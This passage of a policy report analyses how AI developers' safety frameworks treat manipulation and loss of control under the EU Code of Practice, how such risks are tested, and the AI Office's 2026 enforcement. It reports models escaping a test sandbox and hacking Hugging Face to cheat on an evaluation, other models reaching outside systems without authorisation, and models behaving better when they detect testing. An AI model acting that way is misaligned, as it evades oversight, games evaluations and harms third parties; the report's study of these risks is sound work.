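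Microsoft's February 2026 update is harder to interpret because the company named the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act together. Neither SB 53 nor either version of the RAISE Act covers manipulation, so the Code is the only one of the three that Microsoft could have been following on that point. All three remain possible causes of the update's treatment of loss of control. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act was still before the legislature when Microsoft published the update, but the original Act already required developers to test whether a model could evade control.

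Meta's April 2026 revision has several features that match California's law:

- Meta counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does.
- It plans to give authorities summaries of its risk assessments for models used inside the company. SB 53 requires such summaries, normally every three months.
- It promises to explain redactions in its published reports and to justify changes to its framework, which SB 53 also requires.

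The 10^26 figure alone would be weak evidence that Meta drew on SB 53, since Microsoft used it in February 2025, before SB 53 was law. The rule for counting later training and the promises about internal use and redactions are more specific to SB 53. Meta's rules for reviewing the framework are closer to the Code, so the company seems to have consulted both the Code and SB 53.

Meta thoroughly revised its framework but didn't add manipulation. That omission is much more informative than it would be if Meta had left the framework unchanged. Meta's choices look more like an attempt to comply with California's SB 53 than to follow the Code's list, but its own criteria for catastrophic risk, which predate SB 53, would have excluded most manipulation anyway.

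### How much could be chance

With a single non-signatory, even a perfect result would be weak statistical evidence. Two of the seven companies, Amazon and Meta, have no public coverage of manipulation. If coverage had nothing to do with signing, the probability that Meta would be one of those two is:

2 ÷ 7 ≈ 29%

If Amazon had also added manipulation, Meta would have been the only company without it, and the probability of that result by chance would still have been about 14%. If only Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta are counted, the actual result has a 50% probability of occurring by chance.

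This calculation shows that the yes-or-no pattern alone is weak evidence of the Code's effect. It leaves out the dates, the borrowed wording and the companies' own explanations, which make a coincidence less likely.

A larger group of non-signatories would make it easier to isolate the Code's effect, but few have comparable frameworks. METR lists persuasion and manipulation among the risks covered by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which hasn't signed the Code. NVIDIA already covered this risk in March 2025, so its example doesn't contradict the idea that the Code led other companies to add it. But it does show that a developer can decide to cover manipulation without signing the Code.

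### Which companies chose to sign

Companies chose whether to sign, so signatories may have differed from Meta in ways that also affected their frameworks. Microsoft, for example, had commercial reasons to sign, and those reasons might have led it to revise its list even if it hadn't signed.

A simpler form of self-selection, in which companies signed because they already covered the four risks, is less plausible because none of the seven frameworks listed manipulation in July 2025. OpenAI is the clearest counterexample because it had dropped persuasion from its framework about three months before agreeing to the Code, which included manipulation.

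The companies may still have differed in what they were planning, but no public document shows whether they did. Google DeepMind had been researching manipulation and might have added a threshold for it that autumn even without the Code. Meta may have had no such plan, which would have given it one more reason to refuse to sign the Code.

Meta is also an imperfect comparison because the AI Act applies to it too. Meta has not added manipulation to its framework, so the Act has had no visible effect on that risk. The comparison is weaker for loss of control, because European pressure and California's law could both have contributed to Meta's change.

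### Early action and private documents

Developers often respond to rules before those rules take effect. Microsoft named the RAISE Act as a reason for its update almost eleven months before the Act was due to take effect. Companies could also have responded to drafts of the Code, so a comparison that starts in July 2025 might miss part of the Code's influence.

The four headings were available before the final Code came out. One edition of *Safety and Security Framework*, the template on METR's website, drew mainly on the Code's third draft and already listed all four risks. But none of the seven companies' frameworks included manipulation when the final Code came out, so the starting date can't have excluded many early additions of that risk. It might have excluded some additions of loss of control. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) named that risk three months after the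 Code's first draft did, although xAI did not indicate that the draft was the reason.

Google DeepMind may also have started work before the Code was final. It introduced its manipulation threshold on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the final Code was published and a week before California enacted SB 53. Ten weeks is a short time to define a threshold and get it approved. If the draft Code prompted the work, the Code had more influence than the dates suggest, but the company may have been planning the threshold for its own reasons.

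Unpublished documents could change the count in either direction. Amazon would change from a miss to a match if it has given the AI Office a framework with a section on manipulation, and Meta would change from a match to a miss if it has told the office how it assesses manipulation. Only the AI Office and the companies know whether either has happened, so the table reflects only what developers have published.

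### Influence in the other direction

The Code's drafters drew on what companies were already doing, so a resemblance between the Code and a framework doesn't show which came first. This matters most for CBRN and cyber offence, which nearly every framework covered at least partly before the Code's final text appeared.

Even the Code's inclusion of manipulation may have come partly from industry. Its final list resembles the four categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, with manipulation replacing persuasion and loss of control replacing model autonomy. A direct link to OpenAI is a guess, because the drafters credited industry practice only in general terms and also looked at international frameworks.

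If OpenAI was one of the sources for the Code's list, the Code's contribution was to retain a risk that the company had dropped. OpenAI would then have helped create a requirement that it later had to address in its compliance document.

The American laws also built on company practice. California's legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already created frameworks voluntarily, and it required large developers to publish theirs because their reporting was inconsistent. New York's amendment contains a similar finding. The Seoul commitments, the Code and the state laws therefore influenced one another as well as the companies, and are not fully independent causes.

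### Whether European rules changed policy elsewhere

Legal scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which EU rules change how companies behave outside Europe. It can happen because a company finds it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere, or because other governments copy the European rule.

No scholar or official appears to have argued in detail that the Code's list of risks did or did not affect developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute linked fuller frameworks to compliance deadlines but did not separate the European deadlines from the American ones.

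The company documents give some evidence that the Code's effects extend beyond Europe. Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind added manipulation to their general frameworks, which aren't limited to models sold in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic used separate compliance documents, which keep the European requirement more separate from their main policies. Even so, a company that tests a model before its European release will usually sell much the same model elsewhere, so any tests for manipulation could affect users in other countries.

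American lawmakers show little sign of having copied the list. SB 53, which California enacted less than three months after the Commission published the Code, does not mention manipulation in its definition of catastrophic risk. New York rewrote its definition in early 2026, when the Code had been public for months, and chose California's wording. Illinois did the same. In all three states, a developer can meet the requirement to publish a framework without assessing whether its model could manipulate voters.

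## What developers test for and what the AI Office has asked them

The risks companies list in their frameworks don't always match the ones they test for. Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to its framework in February 2026, but its release of MAI-Thinking-1 four months later included no dangerous-capability evaluations. That model was probably below the legal threshold. xAI reported an assessment of manipulation for Grok 4.20 in April, two months before it added the risk to its framework.

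In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded companies' risk assessment on the tests they had carried out, not on what they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and Mistral an F. The expert panel put OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. The panel found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on automated AI research, and found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a threshold.

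Three of the six indicators behind these grades concern a company's own tests: which dangerous capabilities it looks for, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether it runs trials with people. The other three concern outside scrutiny. A company that did excellent work on biology and hacking could therefore earn a respectable grade even if it did little on manipulation.

### How developers test for manipulation

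The simplest way to test persuasion is to ask people for an opinion, show them an argument and ask again. Anthropic did this in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Its researchers wrote 56 claims on 28 topics about which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument of about 250 words written by a person or a Claude model, and rated the claim again.

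The study measured persuasion by how much participants' ratings changed. As a control, some participants read arguments against undisputed facts, which showed how much ratings changed for reasons other than persuasion. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, changed ratings about as much as arguments written by humans, and the difference was not statistically significant.

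This design is cheap and easy to repeat, but it covers little of what the Code means by manipulation. Participants read one message and answered immediately, whereas the Code emphasises long conversations. Also, the human writers were ordinary participants, not professional campaigners.

OpenAI used a different comparison in its *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024). It had its models reply to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators then rated the persuasiveness of these replies and of real ones from the forum. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. The o1 model scored between 80% and 90%, below the 95% that OpenAI regarded as clearly superhuman. But the evaluators were not the people the replies were meant to persuade, so the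 test did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI has also replaced the human target with a second model. In a test called MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to talk the other into handing over part of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, obtained payments more often than the earlier models in the comparison, partly by asking for only a few dollars. Simulated victims let researchers study deception that they couldn't ethically try on volunteers, but a language model may be much easier or harder to fool than a person. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

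Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closest to the Code's definition of harmful manipulation. It involved 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics, while a comparison group read fixed information without AI. The researchers measured changes in beliefs and behaviour.

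The model changed both, but its success varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict its success. A company that set its threshold by counting instances of flattery or false urgency in a model's answers could therefore miss a model that manipulates people effectively with few such tactics.

### Why a manipulation score is hard to turn into a threshold

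A hacking test has a clear result because the model either gets into the target system or doesn't. Results are less clear in biology because testers can't let anyone build a weapon, but experts can still check whether a set of instructions is correct. A company can then define its threshold in terms of a type of person, such as a novice who uses the model to complete a task that previously required a specialist.

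Persuasion has no obvious equivalent. Most adults can already persuade somebody of something, so a useful tier has to specify how much more persuasive the model is, with whom, and about what. Google DeepMind's results suggest that each of these matters.

The step from a test score to real harm is also longer. Suppose 3 in 100 participants change their minds after a conversation with a model, and a campaign then reaches a million people. If everyone responds as the participants did, 30,000 people change their minds. If only one person in ten finishes the conversation and half of those persuaded later change back, the figure is:

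1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 1,500

Both cases get the same score, but the effect differs by a factor of 20. Cyber evaluations have a milder version of this problem, since a working exploit may do a lot of damage or very little depending on who uses it.

Comparing the model with human persuaders helps only partly. A threshold for superhuman persuasion would miss a model that argued no better than an average canvasser but could hold a million conversations in a day. The Code's definition also includes high-stakes decision-makers, such as finance ministers. For them, the number of conversations hardly matters, and researchers can't recruit a representative sample to test.

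A company could still set a provisional level of belief change at which it will investigate further.

### Tests for loss of control

Developers test for loss of control mainly by measuring abilities a model would need to escape supervision, such as working alone for long periods, and by looking for tendencies such as lying or sabotaging a task.

Google DeepMind researchers took the first approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Five of their tests measured how well a model could reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven measured how well it understood itself and its surroundings. None of the leading models at the time showed a worrying level of either ability. The reasoning behind such tests is that a model without these abilities probably couldn't do severe harm by scheming, whatever its tendencies. The results stop being reassuring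 as models improve, so the company has to repeat the tests.

Testing for tendencies is harder because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as xAI has acknowledged. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, misalignment and autonomous research, particularly its efforts to draw out its models' capabilities. But the institute's panel objected that "detection is not prevention" and was sceptical about relying on methods that inspect a model's internal workings or written reasoning.

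Some of the evidence in 2026 about whether developers can control their models came from tests that went wrong. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in third-party software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems.

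OpenAI's models were undergoing security testing at the time, so a hacking exercise produced evidence about loss of control. A company that assesses the Code's four risks in separate teams would need to make sure that such a result reached both the team covering hacking and the team covering loss of control.

The published tests vary a great deal between companies:

| Company | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
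| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Conversations with human participants | Tests of stealth and situational awareness |
| OpenAI | Persuasion tests before it dropped the category in 2025 | Research on deception and evading safeguards |
| Anthropic | Persuasion study in 2024; later set tiers for manipulation | Tests for scheming and autonomous research |
| Microsoft | Listed, but not tested as a dangerous capability for MAI-Thinking-1 | Listed, but not tested as a dangerous capability for MAI-Thinking-1 |
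| xAI | Assessed for Grok 4.20 before its framework listed the risk | Honesty benchmark and other tests of tendencies |
| Meta | Not a domain in its framework | A domain in its Muse Spark reports |

Amazon's published Nova evaluations cover neither risk as a separate domain.

### The powers in force since August 2026

A regulator could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking for the unpublished results. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to do so. It acts through the AI Office, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four main articles:

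| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have experts evaluate it, and demand access for that purpose |
| 93 | Order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

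A company can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. For example, a company that claimed to have tested for manipulation when it had only written a paragraph about it would risk a fine for the answer itself.

The Commission normally has to take intermediate steps. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, then fine the company if it still doesn't respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before ordering corrective measures, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

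Access to models may prove the Commission's most useful power for checking developers' tests. The Commission can evaluate a model even before its release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, Cornelißen writes. ENISA's expertise is in cyber offence. An equivalent check for manipulation would require recruiting or simulating participants, which takes longer than running a hacking benchmark.

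The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for its evaluations, including rules for appointing independent experts. The law firm CMS says the draft combines potentially broad access with tightly structured rights of defence for companies.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission didn't name the recipients. The requests were a preliminary step that might lead to formal investigations (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

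The requests fell into two groups, the larger of which concerned copyright and transparency. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests in that group went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

The other strand concerned safety and security. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received it, and described four topics:

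- how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

None of these four questions is about which risks a company covers, so a company could answer all four well without ever having assessed manipulation. The list may be incomplete, though. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The AI Office could have asked about coverage in those additional questions.

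The choice of topics is understandable for a first round. A stolen model can do harm in any of the four areas, and outside evaluators can find risks that a company missed, so the AI Office learns something about every risk by asking about these topics first. But the questions don't test whether companies treat the Code's list as a minimum. As Virkkunen describes them, they give a company that omitted a risk no particular reason to add it.

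### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with the AI Office in August, but the Commission did not say whether the first round included them. The Commission took a harder tone in September after further reports about OpenAI's agents. "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, as quoted by Cornelißen. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

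By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises an article by the news outlet Rapporteur.

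These are the reported questions closest to the Code's list. A model that people can't monitor reliably is harder to correct or shut down, so the last question is effectively about loss of control, though it doesn't use the term. Answers to the question about changed risk assessments could also show whether either company revised its tiers after the incidents. No comparable questions have emerged about manipulation, which had no incident of similar prominence to prompt them.

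In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

The legal basis for such investigations is disputed. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face attack, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the exemption covers an agent that attacks another company during a test, the Commission may not be able to penalise the attack. It could still ask whether the developer had properly assessed loss of control before selling the model in Europe. The case would then centre on the company's risk assessment, and therefore on the Code's list.

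### Whether signing the Code made a difference

In 2025, the Commission warned that companies that refused to sign the Code could expect more requests for information. The first round of requests does not clearly follow that pattern. According to Agence Europe, as cited by Cornelißen, it went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Signing may make such contact more likely, because signatories meet the Office in the Signatory Taskforce. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the most visible pressure by December, had both signed.

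It is unclear whether the Commission has contacted Meta, which refused to sign the Code. Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked, and neither did Google or Mistral, both of which signed. Borak names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in recent hacking incidents, so the AI Office had a reason to question Meta apart from its refusal to sign.

The AI Office seems to judge all providers against the Code. Mätzler infers from the office's requests that it expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. For a company like Meta, complying in another way would include the Code's four risks and their tiers.

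The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice from early August, lists all four of the Code's risks, along with threats to fundamental rights, as examples of what providers of the most advanced models must address by law. It makes no exception for providers that have not signed the Code. The notice introduces the risks with "such as", so the list is not a binding minimum.

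Regulators may also oversee some manipulation risks under the Digital Services Act, which requires large services to assess risks to elections, among other things. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. According to Uuk's summary, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface argues that the Digital Services Act should be the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but that the AI Act is still needed for duties concerning the model. She recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. If they did, regulators who found evidence of manipulation on a platform could question the developer about its tests.

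xAI's Grok has also attracted attention under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social network that offers Grok, largely over sexualised images that users generated of real people. That case concerns the platform's handling of illegal content and does not test whether xAI's safety framework meets the Code.

### Guidance on interpreting the Code

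Companies have to rely largely on the Code's text to work out what counts as an adequate tier for manipulation. The AI Office has published answers to common technical and regulatory questions about the rules for general-purpose models, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a more detailed document, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets Commitment 8 on who within a company manages systemic risk. It distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report gives companies a checklist for assigning these responsibilities and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

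This could indirectly improve how developers handle newly added risks. Someone at Microsoft, for example, would have to be responsible for the risk of manipulation and have the staff and computing power to assess it. But the report doesn't interpret the four risk definitions or Measure 4.1, where the public frameworks of Microsoft and OpenAI are weakest.

### The size and speed of the AI Office

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people to check any of this thoroughly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan. The New York Times reported in September that the AI safety unit had about 40 people. McNeil reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office at the end of July, but it is unclear how many were meant for that unit.

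The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That would be about four times the September figure.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the workload. The Code's drafters suggested at least 20 business days for testing most risks. If the AI Office assigned three people to each of the four risks for that long, one model would take:

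4 × 3 × 20 = 240 person-days

This is slightly more than one person's working year, so checking ten models a year would occupy more than a quarter of a 40-person unit, not counting the time spent reading frameworks and investigating incidents. The AI Office could use outside experts to reduce the load, but it can't independently repeat every developer's tests.

Politicians have complained about speed as well as size. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

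In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. According to Uuk, they were especially concerned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

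The Commission has responded mainly by pointing to its actions. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser on model testing and evaluation, and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might be the quickest way for the AI Office to learn that a company is not testing for a risk it lists.

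The criticism that the AI Office has been slow is only partly fair. The Office sent its first requests three weeks after gaining its powers and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in detail by November. The criticism of its staffing is harder to answer. Outside advisers can help design a manipulation study, but the Office would still need permanent staff to read every company's results and follow up on the gaps.
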